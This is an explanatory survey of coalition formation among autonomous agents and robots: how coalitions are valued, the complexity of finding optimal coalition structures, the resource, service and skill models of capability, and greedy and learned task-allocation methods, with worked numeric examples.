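# Coalition formation among autonomous agents for completing tasks: classic models and their open problems

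## What it means for agents to form coalitions for tasks

Coalition formation is the process by which autonomous agents divide into groups to carry out tasks. It is part of multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science concerned with independent programs or robots that share an environment, and it takes much of its mathematics from game theory. In this field, an agent is a program or robot that can act and make agreements on its own. A task is a piece of work that earns a reward when completed. A coalition is a group of agents that works together on a task, and by convention an agent working alone counts as a coalition of one.

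Suppose a transport company has trucks, lift-trucks and a helicopter, and a customer wants 10,000 flowers moved. The order needs a group of vehicles, because trucks cannot load themselves and lift-trucks are no use over long distances. The group needs only enough trucks to hold the flowers and enough lift-trucks to load them. An extra truck would just burn fuel, and the helicopter is so expensive to fly that it is worth sending only if the trucks would be too slow. Any surplus vehicle could also be serving another customer.

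A group can also be worth forming for a task that one agent could do alone, if several agents would do it more efficiently. Onn Shehory and Sarit Kraus allow for such tasks in *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (1998). Whether or not the task requires a group, someone has to compare the possible groups, and the models need numbers to do this.

### Putting a value on a group

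The value of a coalition C, written v(C), measures how much the coalition achieves or earns. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1998) treats this value as the money the coalition receives from outside for accomplishing tasks, minus the cost of the resources it uses. In a simple game, v(C) is 1 if the coalition can complete the task and 0 if it cannot. The characteristic function is the table or rule that gives v(C) for every possible coalition.

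A coalition structure is a division of all the agents into coalitions, with each agent in exactly one. Shehory and Kraus also study overlapping coalitions, where an agent can serve in several at once, but one coalition per agent is the standard case. Three agents can form seven coalitions: three singles, three pairs and the full trio. They can divide into coalitions in five ways: all separate, all together, or one of the three pairs with the remaining agent alone. The welfare of a coalition structure is the sum of the values of its coalitions, and coalition structure generation is the problem of finding the structure with the highest welfare.

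A four-agent example from *Coalition Structure Generation* (2015), a survey by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, illustrates this and recurs throughout.

| Singles | Value | Pairs | Value | Larger groups | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 30 | {1,2} | 50 | {1,2,3} | 90 |
| {2} | 40 | {1,3} | 60 | {1,2,4} | 120 |
| {3} | 25 | {1,4} | 80 | {1,3,4} | 100 |
| {4} | 45 | {2,3} | 55 | {2,3,4} | 115 |
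| | | {2,4} | 70 | {1,2,3,4} | 140 |
| | | {3,4} | 80 | | |

The four agents' welfare is 30 + 40 + 25 + 45 = 140 if they all work alone, and also 140 if they all work together. The best division is {1}, {2}, {3,4}, worth 30 + 40 + 80 = 150, since agents 3 and 4 gain 10 by pairing up. The section "Finding the best division of the agents exactly" derives this result step by step. Every pair that includes agent 2 earns less than its two members would earn separately. For example, agents 1 and 2 lose 20 by teaming up.

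Assigning each coalition a single value assumes that outsiders don't affect that value. Sandholm and colleagues point out that they often do. Two coalitions may draw on the same scarce resource and raise each other's costs, or their goals may partly overlap, so that one coalition's work lowers the other's costs. A model that allows for this needs a separate value for a coalition in every coalition structure that contains it, which makes the model much harder to work with. Assigning a single value also assumes that members can split the proceeds as they like. In the textbook chapter *Computational Coalition Formation*, Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings give the counterexample of researchers from different universities who write a paper together. Each gets credit towards promotion from their own university and can't transfer it to a co-author.

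### Whether bigger is always better

For years theorists mostly studied superadditive settings, where the case in the table above could not arise. A setting is superadditive if merging two disjoint coalitions never lowers their total value, so v(C ∪ D) ≥ v(C) + v(D). There is then no need to search for the best division, because putting all the agents into one coalition (the "grand coalition") is always at least as good as any other division.

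Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability* (1994), give a reasonable argument that superadditivity is the normal case. Two groups that merge can at worst "coordinate" by ignoring each other, so they should never end up with less than before. In their example, three postmen start from one post office, each with letters for two addresses, and each has to walk 4 units to deliver them and return. If any two pool their letters, one of them can deliver everything by walking 5 units instead of the 8 they would walk separately, which saves 3. If all three pool their letters, one can walk 8 units instead of 12, which saves 4. If the value of a coalition is the distance it saves, a lone postman is worth 0, a pair 3, and the trio 4, so adding the third postman to any pair raises its value by 1.

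Sandholm and colleagues reply that the members of a coalition cannot ignore each other without some loss. Members have to communicate, which uses resources. A large group's joint planning problem may also be harder to solve than the separate problems of its parts, so with limited computing power the group settles for a worse plan. Or time may run out before everyone has coordinated. Companies that merge their operations may even face antitrust penalties.

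Merging coalitions can also mean that fewer tasks get done. In Shehory and Kraus's methods, each coalition takes on one task, so if two coalitions that could each have served a customer merge, one customer goes unserved, however well the members work together. The postmen avoid this problem because a merged group still delivers all of its letters. The classic argument for merging therefore holds only where a merged coalition can do everything its parts were doing, without extra effort or expense.

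### Common goals, separate interests

Some agents share a single goal. For example, a transport company wants the highest total payoff from its trucks, regardless of which truck earns it. Elkind and colleagues observe that for such cooperative agents, it is enough to find the best way of splitting them into teams. Self-interested agents, each acting for a different owner, care about their own payoff. If the trucks belonged to rival hauliers, a good division would work only if each haulier had a reason to accept it.

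Sandholm and colleagues break coalition formation into three activities:

1. dividing the agents into coalitions, which is coalition structure generation;
2. coordinating within each coalition, which means pooling the members' tasks and resources and solving the joint problem as well as possible;
3. sharing the value that each coalition earns among its members.

Self-interested agents cannot tell which coalition they want to join until they know what share of the payoff they would receive, so the division of payoffs affects every other part of coalition formation. Cooperative agents can skip this division or treat it as bookkeeping.

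Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example in which an agent prefers a coalition that saves less in total. Three agents move about on a grid and push tiles into holes. Each has one hole to fill, which would take it 7 steps alone, and they can save steps by helping one another. All three together save the most, 17 steps, but agent 1's share of that is only 4, whereas it would save 6 in a pair with either of the others. The agents have no money and can trade only indivisible favours, such as filling another agent's hole, so the other two cannot raise agent 1's share by just the right amount. Agent 1 therefore prefers a pair, although a pair saves only 12 steps in total and leaves the third agent with no saving.

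The welfare-maximising division into coalitions matters even to self-interested agents if they can pay each other. Rahwan and colleagues note that a way of sharing rewards can be stable in the sense of the core, meaning that no group could earn more by leaving together, only if the agents have formed a coalition structure with the highest possible welfare. The section "Dividing the reward so that members stay" covers this.

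### How the field began

Before computer scientists modeled coalitions, they had a way to assign tasks one contract at a time. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of processors in which any processor with a task to assign acts as the manager for that task. The manager announces the task, along with a deadline and a description of who may bid. Idle processors rank the announcements they have received and bid on a suitable one, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it judges best. The winner may then split up the task and act as manager for the parts.

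Smith's main example was a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. A manager needed several sensors at once, spread over its part of the area, and chose a set of bidders to cover it. But each contract was between the manager and one contractor, and the sensors bid separately and made no agreement with one another. This is why Zlotkin and Rosenschein later described the Contract Net as essentially bilateral, even though many agents take part.

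Game theorists had analysed groups for decades, and had worked out what makes a division of rewards fair and when a group would have reason to break away. According to Rahwan and colleagues, game theorists concentrated on the properties of such outcomes and did little to develop algorithms for reaching them.

The two lines of research met at a European workshop on autonomous agents in August 1993, where Ketchpel, Shehory and Kraus, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein each presented a paper on coalition formation. Shehory and Kraus published theirs as *Coalition formation among autonomous agents* (1995). It gives two algorithms for forming coalitions and distributing the payoff, along with the amount of computation and number of messages each requires. Shehory and Kraus assumed a superadditive setting, as did Zlotkin and Rosenschein. All three papers also assume that every agent knows the value of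 every coalition.

Ketchpel dropped that last assumption a year later, in *Forming Coalitions in the Face of Uncertain Rewards* (1994). He had in mind technology startups, where a scientist with an idea, backers with money, and a president with standing in the industry each have their own view of what the venture will be worth. In his worked example, agent A expects a partnership to earn 100 and agent B expects 80. A starts by offering B a fixed payment of 60, and B offers A 15. Both would rather pay the other and keep the remainder, so they raise their offers step by step until one prefers to take the money. B accepts when A offers 63. A now manages the partnership and owes B 63 whatever happens, so A loses money if the venture earns less than that. Ketchpel proved that under this procedure the agent with the higher estimate always becomes the manager. The more optimistic partner therefore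 bears the risk, which seems fair, but the procedure doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

*Task Allocation via Coalition Formation Among Autonomous Agents* (Shehory and Kraus, 1995) made tasks central to coalition formation. The agents are given a list of tasks and must assign a group to each. They do this with a distributed greedy method, described in "Building coalitions one at a time: the greedy method of Shehory and Kraus". The 1998 article extended the work to overlapping coalitions, tasks that must be done in a certain order, and systems that agents can enter and leave. In 2014 it won an Influential Paper Award from IFAAMAS, the international foundation for research on autonomous agents. The basic definitions have hardly changed since. *Subspace-Focused Search for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) still starts from a set of agents, a value for each coalition, and the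 search for the most valuable partition.

### Why the best division is hard to find

With four agents, one can list every division into coalitions and add up the values, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Each of n agents is either in or out of a given coalition, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible coalitions, excluding the empty one. The number of coalition structures, called the Bell number, grows much faster. Adding a fourth agent to the five divisions of three agents shows why. The new agent can join any existing coalition or stay alone, so each division with k coalitions produces k + 1 new divisions. The one division with a single coalition produces 2, the three with two coalitions produce 3 each, and the one with three coalitions produces 4, for a total of 2 + 9 + 4 = 15.

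| Agents | Possible coalitions | Coalition structures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 8.5 × 10²³ |

*Bell or exponential numbers*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives the number of structures for 4 and 10 agents, and *Bell Numbers*, from the online calculator dCode, gives the number for 30. A computer checking a billion structures per second would need about 27 million years to check them all for 30 agents.

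There are better methods than checking every coalition structure, but they have limits because coalition structure generation is NP-hard. It is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves all cases of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof uses an older problem, set packing, which asks whether a collection of sets contains q sets, no two of which share a member. If the members are treated as agents, and each set in the collection is worth 1 and every other coalition 0, then q such sets exist exactly when some coalition structure is worth at least q. A fast method for coalition structure generation would therefore also solve set packing.

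One response is to accept a suboptimal answer with a guarantee on how far it can fall short. The approximation factor is an upper bound on the ratio of the maximum welfare to the welfare of the returned answer. With a factor of 2, the returned answer always achieves at least half the maximum welfare, whatever the values in the table. In the four-agent example, the grand coalition earns 140 and the maximum is 150, a ratio of about 1.07, but that ratio is not guaranteed for other tables.

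Another response is to use an anytime algorithm, which can stop early and still return a usable answer, but finds better answers with more time. This suits agents that do not know how long they have or whose computation may be interrupted. Sandholm and colleagues combined the two ideas in an anytime algorithm whose guaranteed factor shrinks as the search goes on.

All of this assumes that the coalition values are known. For 30 agents, a table of these values has over a billion entries, and Elkind and colleagues note that in practice people look for settings where a shorter description is enough. Computing even one entry can be hard. Calculating how much two postmen save by working together, for example, requires finding the shortest round trip through all their addresses. If a coalition has never worked together, its value may be only an estimate, as with Ketchpel's two partners, whose estimates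 of 100 and 80 could not both be right.

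## Which groups can do which tasks

A coalition's value depends on which tasks it can do, and nobody can test every coalition when there are a billion possible ones. Designers therefore describe each agent and each task separately, then choose a rule for deciding from those descriptions whether a group can do a task. The usual rules treat an agent's abilities as quantities, roles or skills. Different rules can give different results for the same robots and task, and some make it much harder than others to pick a good group.

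### Quantities, roles and skills

In the resource model, which Shehory and Kraus use, each agent i holds an amount bᵢ(k) of each resource k, and each task needs an amount t(k). A coalition can do the task when the sum of its members' bᵢ(k) is at least t(k) for every k. For example, if each truck holds 4,000 flowers, three trucks have enough space for an order of 10,000, but two do not.

Cargo space, fuel and money add up in this way, but a robot's sensors and arms do not, because one robot cannot lend its camera to another. Vig and Adams, in *Market-Based Multi-robot Coalition Formation*, therefore describe a task by its roles, which they call services. Pushing a box, for example, may take two pushers and a watcher. A robot's equipment determines which roles it can fill. In one of their simulations, foraging requires a camera, a gripper and sonar, while sentry duty requires only a laser range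 finder. In this service model, a coalition can do a task if it can assign each role to a different member able to fill it.

Bachrach and Rosenschein (2008) introduced coalitional skill games, in which each agent has a set of skills and each task requires a set of skills. A coalition can do a task if, for every required skill, at least one member has it. Having more than one member with the same skill makes no difference.

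If a pusher needs a bumper, a watcher needs a camera, and every available robot has one of each, then each of the three models requires a different number of robots to push the box.

| Model | What the group must have | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | a bumper and a camera somewhere in the group | 1 |
| Resources | two bumpers and one camera in total | 2 |
| Services | two pushers and a separate watcher | 3 |

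Two robots are enough under the resource model, since they have two bumpers and two cameras between them. But the pair can't do the task under the service model, because both robots would be busy pushing and neither would be free to watch.

The models can also give different results when there are plenty of robots. Together, a robot with a camera and sonar and another with only a gripper have everything foraging requires, but neither can forage. Any group that can fill all the roles also has the necessary equipment in total, so for robots the resource model is wrong only when it accepts a group that would fail.

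Skill games suit abilities that are not used up when agents use them. Bachrach and Rosenschein's example is a group of phone companies whose transmitters reach different clients. Serving one client does not stop a company from serving another, so a coalition can earn money from every client that any member reaches. A coalition's value is then the total payment for all the tasks its members' skills cover. If payments are positive, adding a member never lowers this value.

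Bachrach, Meir and colleagues (2010) prove in *Coalitional Structure Generation in Skill Games* that a skill game can reproduce any table of coalition values if payments can also be negative. They give each agent its own skill and each coalition a task that requires all its members' skills. The task pays the coalition's value minus the total payment for the tasks of its smaller groups. In the four-agent example from the previous section, agents 1 and 2 are worth 30 and 40 alone but only 50 together, so the task requiring both their skills pays −20. The task for agents 3 and 4 pays 10. This works for any number of agents, but it can take as many tasks as there are coalitions, and the description is then no shorter than the original table.

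Rahwan and colleagues describe a later version that gives each agent a level in each skill instead of a yes or no. The members' levels add up, as in the resource model. The coalition's value depends on how close the total comes to a goal, so a coalition that falls slightly short can still have some value.

### The smallest group for one task

Travis Service and Julie Adams prove in *Coalition formation for task allocation* (2011) that, under the resource model, finding the smallest group of agents that can do a single task is NP-hard. Checking whether any group can do the task is easy, because one can add up all the agents' resources and compare the total with what the task requires.

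The proof that finding the smallest capable group is NP-hard starts from set cover, a well-known NP-hard problem. Set cover asks for the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every item on a list. Let each item be a resource of which the task needs one unit, and let each set be an agent that holds one unit of each resource in the set. A group of agents can do the task exactly when the corresponding sets cover the list, so a fast method for finding the smallest capable group would also solve set cover fast. The same argument applies to skills, since all the quantities are 0 or 1.

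Choosing the agent with the most skills first can lead to a larger team than the task needs. For example, a task might need skills a to f. Agent 1 has a, b and c, agent 2 has d, e and f, and agent 3 has a, b, d and e. Agent 3 has the most skills but lacks c and f, so a team that starts with it also needs agent 1 for c and agent 2 for f. Agents 1 and 2 can do the task without agent 3.

Under the service model, the problem becomes easy because the smallest capable group has exactly one robot per role, so one only has to find a robot for each role. Service and Adams treat this as bipartite matching. They connect each role to every robot that can fill it, then choose connections so that each role gets a different robot. With n robots, this takes O(n^2.5) time, meaning that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to n^2.5.

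Matching is fast because an early mistake is easy to repair. Suppose a task needs a forager and a tracker. Robot 1 can do either job, but robot 5 can only track. If robot 1 is assigned to tracking first, no robot is left to forage. The algorithm then moves robot 1 to foraging and gives tracking to robot 5. It repeats such chains of reassignments until every role is filled. If a role is still empty and no chain can fill another role, no group can do the task.

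The service model is therefore both more realistic for robots and easier to compute with. It is easier because each robot contributes to only one requirement. In the resource model, an agent can help meet many requirements at once, and the overlaps between agents make it hard to tell which agents the group doesn't need.

### Choosing among many tasks

This advantage disappears when there are several tasks and too few agents to do them all. The aim is then to choose tasks, and a separate group for each, to earn the highest total reward. One simple method is to do only the most valuable task that the agents can manage. With m tasks, this earns at least 1/m of the best possible total, because the best plan includes at most m tasks and none is worth more than the one chosen. Service and Adams prove that, unless P = NP (which would mean that NP-hard problems such as set packing have fast solutions),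 no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor of O(m^(1−ε)) for any ε above zero. With ε = 0.1 and 100 tasks, m^(1−ε) is about 63, not far below the simple method's factor of 100.

This proof uses the independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked. Each point becomes a task worth 1, and each link becomes an agent that both tasks at its ends need, so only one of those two tasks can be done. The agents can therefore complete a set of tasks together exactly when no two of its points are linked, and the total reward is the size of that independent set. Computer scientists already knew that the largest independent set is this hard to approximate. Each agent has only one ability, so the proof works whether abilities are resources or services.

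Suppose one task needs all nine agents and nine other tasks need one agent each, with every task worth 1. The big task earns 1, while the small ones together earn 9. The right choice is obvious here but may not be in a large network of overlapping demands. The hard cases depend on tasks that need large groups. If no coalition can have more than k members, a greedy method guarantees a result within a factor of k + 1 of the optimum, as the next section explains.

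These results concern the worst case, so a method without a guarantee may still do well on ordinary tasks. Vig and Adams built one such method, RACHNA, which auctions robots to tasks. For each role, a software broker quotes the lowest wage at which a suitable robot would switch to a new task. A task gets the robots it needs if its reward covers their wages. Bidding ends after a full round in which no assignments change.

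In one simulation of RACHNA, ten robots were doing three tasks worth 70, 40 and 45, with robot 7 idle, when an urgent task worth 50 arrived. It needed two pushers and a tracker. It got robot 7 at the minimum wage of 5 and outbid the task worth 45 for robots 6 and 8, whose wages rose to 10 and 20. The task worth 45 had to stop, and the total reward rose from 155 to 160. This was the best possible result, since doing all four tasks would have needed five pushers and there were only four. In further simulations, RACHNA produced a higher average reward than either random assignment or a greedy method that took the best task first. But it slowed down as the number of services grew with the number of robots fixed, because fewer robots were interchangeable.

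Skill games can be hard even with a single task, if several coalitions can each do it and be paid for it. Bachrach and colleagues give the example of rescuers splitting into teams, each of which needs a firefighter, a medic and a stretcher-carrier to get someone out of a burning room. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether the agents can form even two capable teams. (An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check.) The difficulty is in finding one split of the agents that gives both teams an owner of every required skill.

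If exactly two agents have each skill, the split is easy to find. Any agent can start in team A. Everyone who shares a skill with it goes in team B, everyone who shares a skill with those agents goes in team A, and so on. This fails only if two agents who share a skill end up in the same team, as when there are three agents and each pair shares a different skill. Bachrach and colleagues extend the positive result to games with few tasks in which the pattern of shared skills is close to a tree, with few loops.

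### When many agents are alike

A fire service may have hundreds of rescuers but only a few types. Agents with the same abilities are interchangeable in a coalition, so a planner only has to decide how many of each type to send. Service and Adams use this in an exact algorithm for finding the best allocation when the number of agent types, j, is fixed.

In the simplest case, all agents are of one type. Suppose six identical robots can choose among three tasks. Task A needs four robots and is worth 10, B needs three and is worth 7, and C needs three and is worth 6. Task A is worth the most, both in total and per robot, but doing it leaves only two robots, too few for either of the others. Doing B and C instead uses all six robots and is worth 13. Dynamic programming finds this better choice by considering the tasks one at a time and recording the best total for every number of robots.

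| Tasks considered | 0–2 robots | 3 robots | 4 robots | 5 robots | 6 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 13 |

The last entry is the larger of two totals. Without C, the six robots earn 10, the figure directly above. With C, three robots earn 6 and the other three earn at most 7 from A and B, as the row above shows, for a total of 13. The best plan is therefore to do B and C and leave out A.

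With j types of agents, each entry in the table specifies how many agents of each type are available. Each task has roughly n^j entries, and for each entry the algorithm considers up to about n^j groups to send. With m tasks, the running time is O(n^(2j) m). For identical agents (j = 1), this is O(n²m), which is manageable even for thousands of robots.

Vig and Adams's simulation has ten robots of four types: two can forage or track, four can push or stand guard, two can only track, and two can only stand guard. There are 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 135 ways to choose how many of each type to use, compared with 1,024 subsets of the ten robots.

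*Complexity of coalition structure generation* (Aziz and de Keijzer, 2011) extends the idea beyond lists of tasks. Two agents are the same type if swapping one for the other never changes any coalition's value. The paper gives an algorithm that finds the best way to divide all the agents into coalitions, provided that adding a member never lowers a coalition's value. For each combination of agents, the algorithm tries every possible first coalition and adds its value to the best total for the remaining agents, which it has already computed. The running time is polynomial if the number of types is fixed and coalition values are quick to look up.

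Rahwan and colleagues report that this kind of method can solve cases with 100 agents of five types in seconds on a desktop computer. With 20 agents of each type, the table has 21⁵ entries, or about 4 million. If all 100 agents were different, they could form about 10³⁰ coalitions.

For skill games, the best division can therefore be computed in polynomial time when the number of skills is fixed, because agents with the same skills are of the same type and k skills allow at most 2^k types. This doesn't contradict the hardness result for a single task, because that proof needs the number of skills to grow. The guarantee may not help much in practice. Five skills allow up to 32 types, and a running time that grows like n^64 is useless even for ten agents. The method works well when the agents fall into only a few types, as in Aziz and de Keijzer's example of firemen, policemen and medics.

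The planner also has to know which type each agent belongs to. Aziz and de Keijzer show that discovering this from coalition values alone can take exponentially many queries, even when there are only two types. Suppose every group of more than half the agents succeeds and every group of fewer than half fails. Of the groups with exactly half the agents, only one succeeds. Its members are one type and everyone else is the other. The only way to tell the types apart is to test half-sized groups until one succeeds. With 30 agents there are about 155 million such groups, so the search takes about 78 million tests on average. Accurate descriptions of individual agents make this search unnecessary.

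### Where the descriptions come from

All these results take the lists of abilities as given. For their simulation, Vig and Adams wrote a table of the equipment each service requires and the robots that can provide it. A robot listed for object tracking may still have a dirty camera or track objects badly. Vig and Adams name sensor failure as a difficulty of real environments, and add that it can be hard to estimate how well a new coalition will do a task before it forms.

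Small errors matter more in a group with no spare members. If a task has three roles and each robot independently has a 90% chance of performing its role, all three succeed only about 73% of the time. The group is still capable under the service model. A fourth robot might be a sensible reserve, but a method that selects the smallest capable group would leave it out.

When agents belong to different owners, they may have to describe themselves and may have reasons to exaggerate. In RACHNA, robots whose services are in high demand are the most likely to get work, and competition for them drives up their wages. A robot's owner could therefore profit by claiming a scarce ability that the robot lacks, at least until the robot fails at a task. *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* examines whether a potential coalition partner can gain by lying about its goals or capabilities.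 The resource, service and skill models do not check such claims. An agent can instead learn from experience what its partners can actually do, as described in "Choosing partners by trust and experience".

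## Building coalitions one at a time: the greedy method of Shehory and Kraus

When most agents have different abilities, the shortcuts for interchangeable agents no longer help, and no fast method comes close to the best allocation in every case. Shehory and Kraus accepted this limit and used a greedy method, in which the agents form one coalition at a time, always choosing the one that looks best among those the free agents could still form, and never undo a choice. The agents are cooperative, and they do the calculations and make the decisions themselves by exchanging messages, without a central planner.

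### How the algorithm runs

The designer first chooses a maximum coalition size, k, which rules out most coalitions. Thirty agents can form over a billion coalitions, but only 174,436 have five members or fewer, and only 4,525 have three or fewer. The agents then proceed as follows.

1. They divide the permitted coalitions among themselves, and each agent calculates the values of its share. A coalition's value is what it would earn from the best available task that it can do.
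2. Each agent announces the coalition on its list with the lowest weight, a measure explained below.
3. The agents compare the announcements. The coalition with the lowest weight of all forms and takes its task.
4. Its members leave the pool, so every other coalition that includes one of them drops out. The agents recalculate the value of any remaining coalition that was counting on the task just taken.
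5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they run out of agents or of tasks that the remaining agents can do.

Shehory and Kraus derive the weight by treating the problem as one of minimizing cost. They define a coalition's cost as 1/v(C), so a more valuable coalition has a lower cost, and its weight as this cost divided by the number of members. The weight is therefore 1 divided by the product of value and size, and the coalition with the highest product has the lowest weight. A pair worth 50 has a product of 2 × 50 = 100, so its weight is lower than that of a single agent worth 90.

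With n agents, the number of coalitions of up to k members grows at most in proportion to n^k. The agents may have to check each coalition against all m tasks, so the running time is O(n^k m). Doubling the number of agents multiplies the running time by about 8 when k is 3 and by about 32 when k is 5, so the method is practical only when small teams are enough.

It is also an anytime method. If the agents have to stop after three rounds, three coalitions already have their tasks.

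The four-agent table from the first section illustrates the greedy rule if we ignore tasks and take the coalition values as given.

| Cap k | Coalitions in the order they form | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | {1,4}, then {2,3} | 80 + 55 = 135 |
| 2 | {3,4}, then {1,2} | 80 + 50 = 130 |
| 3 | {1,2,4}, then {3} | 120 + 25 = 145 |
| 4 | {1,2,3,4} | 140 |

With a cap of two, {1,4} and {3,4} tie for the lowest weight, since both are worth 80, and the result depends on how the agents break the tie. The maximum welfare is 150, from {1}, {2} and {3,4}. The second row starts correctly with {3,4} but then pairs agents 1 and 2, who earn 50 together when they would earn 70 separately. They team up because the pair scores 2 × 50 = 100, while agent 2 alone scores only 40. Dividing by size gives larger coalitions an advantage even when their members hinder each other. Raising the cap from three to four makes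 the result worse because the grand coalition becomes available and has the best score.

### A bound borrowed from set cover

Václav Chvátal used the same weight in 1979 for a version of set cover in which each set has a cost and the aim is to cover every item at the lowest total cost. His heuristic repeatedly picks the set with the lowest cost per item not yet covered. If no set has more than k items, the total cost is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times the lowest possible. This sum grows like the logarithm of k, from 1.5 for k = 2 to about 2.9 for k = 10.

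To see why, suppose the lowest-cost solution includes a set that covers three items and costs 6. When the heuristic covers the first of these items, it could choose this set at a cost of 2 per item, so the first item costs at most 2. When it covers the second, the set would still cover two new items at 3 each, so the second costs at most 3. The last item costs at most 6. Together the three items cost at most 11, which is 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3). The same reasoning applies to every set in the lowest-cost solution.

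Shehory and Kraus give a logarithmic bound of this kind for the total cost of the coalitions. But Chvátal's argument depends on the good set remaining available after the heuristic has covered some of its items. If each agent can belong to only one coalition, {1,2} can no longer form once agent 1 has joined another group, and agent 2 may be worth much less alone. For disjoint coalitions, the argument therefore needs a strong condition: the members left over from a good coalition must be worth at least as much as the whole coalition was.

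Without this condition, the bound can fail with only two agents. Suppose agent 1 is worth 100 alone, agent 2 is worth 0.1 alone, and together they are worth 10. Agent 1 scores 100 and the pair scores 20, so agent 1 forms a coalition alone, which leaves agent 2 alone too. Their costs are 1/100 and 1/0.1, which add up to 10.01. As a pair, they would have cost 1/10. The greedy result therefore costs about 100 times as much as the pair, whereas the formula for k = 2 would allow 1.5 times.

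### Low cost and high value

In this example, a designer would want the higher-cost division, since it earns 100.1 instead of 10. Service and Adams object to Shehory and Kraus's measure because a low total cost does not imply a high total value, or utility, which is what most people care about when they assign tasks.

The measure can also favour a division that earns very little. Suppose five drones can either make separate deliveries worth 100 each or together carry one load worth 21. The separate deliveries earn 500 and have a total cost of 5 × 1/100 = 0.05. The shared load earns 21 and has a cost of 1/21, or about 0.048, so Shehory and Kraus's rule chooses it. The rule correctly finds the division with the lower cost. The problem is in the measure, because every coalition, even a productive one, adds to the sum of reciprocals.

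Service and Adams change the rule so that in each round the agents form the coalition with the highest value, regardless of its size. The running time is still O(n^k m), but the method now guarantees a utility within a factor of k + 1 of the best possible. The proof counts how many assignments in the best plan each choice rules out. A new coalition has at most k members, each with at most one assignment in the best plan, so using them rules out at most k assignments. Using the task can rule out one more, if the best plan gives it to a different coalition. None of these assignments, at most k + 1 in all, is worth more than the one just made, or the agents would have chosen it first.

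The loss can come very close to this limit. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can do task A together for 11. Agent 1 can also do task B alone for 10, agent 2 can do task C alone for 10, and agent 3 can do only task A, also for 10. The greedy rule sends agents 1 and 2 to task A because 11 is the highest value. Nobody is left for B or C, and agent 3 has nothing to do. The agents earn 11 when they could have earned 30 by working alone. If the pair's value were only slightly above 10, the ratio would be just under 3.

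It may be possible to improve on k + 1, though not by much. Service and Adams show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than k/log k. Their proof uses set packing with sets of at most k members. Each set becomes a task that only the agents in that set can do together, so a better guarantee for coalitions would also give a better one for set packing, which complexity theorists had already ruled out. A larger cap therefore allows better teams but weakens the guarantee that any fast algorithm can give when choosing among them.

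Service and Adams have a much faster version for robots under the service model, in which each role needs a different robot. A task in this model has the same value whichever capable robots do it, so the planner doesn't need to list coalitions. It goes through the tasks from most to least valuable, uses matching to check whether the free robots can fill the roles, and assigns them if they can. It never needs to recheck a task that fails, because the pool of free robots only shrinks. For a fixed cap, this takes O(n^1.5 m) time. With 100 robots and a cap of four, n^1.5 is 1,000 and n^4 is 100 million.

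Service and Adams prove that no algorithm can guarantee both low cost and high utility. The two agents worth 100 and 0.1, for example, can only work apart or together. Working apart costs about 100 times the minimum, and working together yields about a tenth of the maximum utility. More extreme values can make both ratios arbitrarily bad. Every algorithm, however slow, has to return one of these two divisions, so a designer has to decide which measure matters.

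On the four-agent table, the two rules form the same coalitions for every cap, so choosing by value also gives 130 or 135, then 145 and 140. The guarantee on utility protects against bad cases but does not ensure a better answer in ordinary ones.

### Several coalitions, ordered tasks and open systems

Putting each agent in only one coalition can waste much of its capacity. If a truck with room for 4,000 flowers joins an order that needs space for 1,000, three-quarters of the truck stays empty. Shehory and Kraus make this point in *Formation of overlapping coalitions for precedence-ordered task-execution among autonomous agents* (1996), and let an agent serve in several coalitions at once. After each round, the coalition's members return to the pool with their unused resources, and an agent drops out only when it has none left.

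This version is closer to set cover, where sets may overlap, so Chvátal's reasoning suits it better. The fit is still imperfect because a truck with most of its space already committed can offer only the remaining space to the next coalition.

The same paper deals with tasks that the agents must do in a certain order. Shehory and Kraus's agents consider a task together with everything that has to precede it, because judging each task by its own reward would be a mistake. Suppose the agents have time for two tasks. Clearing a road is worth 5, delivering medicine along that road is worth 100, and an unrelated survey is worth 40. The delivery cannot come first, so agents that compared only the tasks they could start at once would choose the survey. They would then have time only for the road and finish with 45. Shehory and Kraus's agents instead count the road and the delivery as a package worth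 105.

*Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* also covers open systems, where agents and tasks come and go. A method that forms one coalition per round adapts to this fairly easily, since the next round can include new agents and tasks without disturbing existing coalitions. But if a valuable task arrives just after the only suitable agent has been assigned to a minor one, the greedy method has no step for calling that agent back.

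Shehory, Sycara and Jha (1997), in *Multi-agent Coordination through Coalition Formation*, used the algorithms in a working system whose agents gathered and filtered information from the web to support people's decisions. They found some of the assumptions too restrictive for a real system and showed how to relax them. Gerber and Klusch, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, later proposed a scheme for agents with imperfect information about the tasks and about one another. Each agent runs simulations to look for promising coalitions among the agents it knows, so it does not need a complete list of every agent in the system.

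### Learning which task to take next

A greedy rule takes no account of future tasks. *Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a rule that delivery drones (autonomous aerial vehicles, or AAVs) learn from experience. The drones pick up and deliver goods while new orders keep arriving, each with a weight and a time window. Heavy drones carry 30 kg at 10 metres per second, and light ones carry 10 kg at 20 metres per second. Coalitions overlap because several drones can share an order and each drone can contribute to a series of orders, stopping at depots to load or unload.

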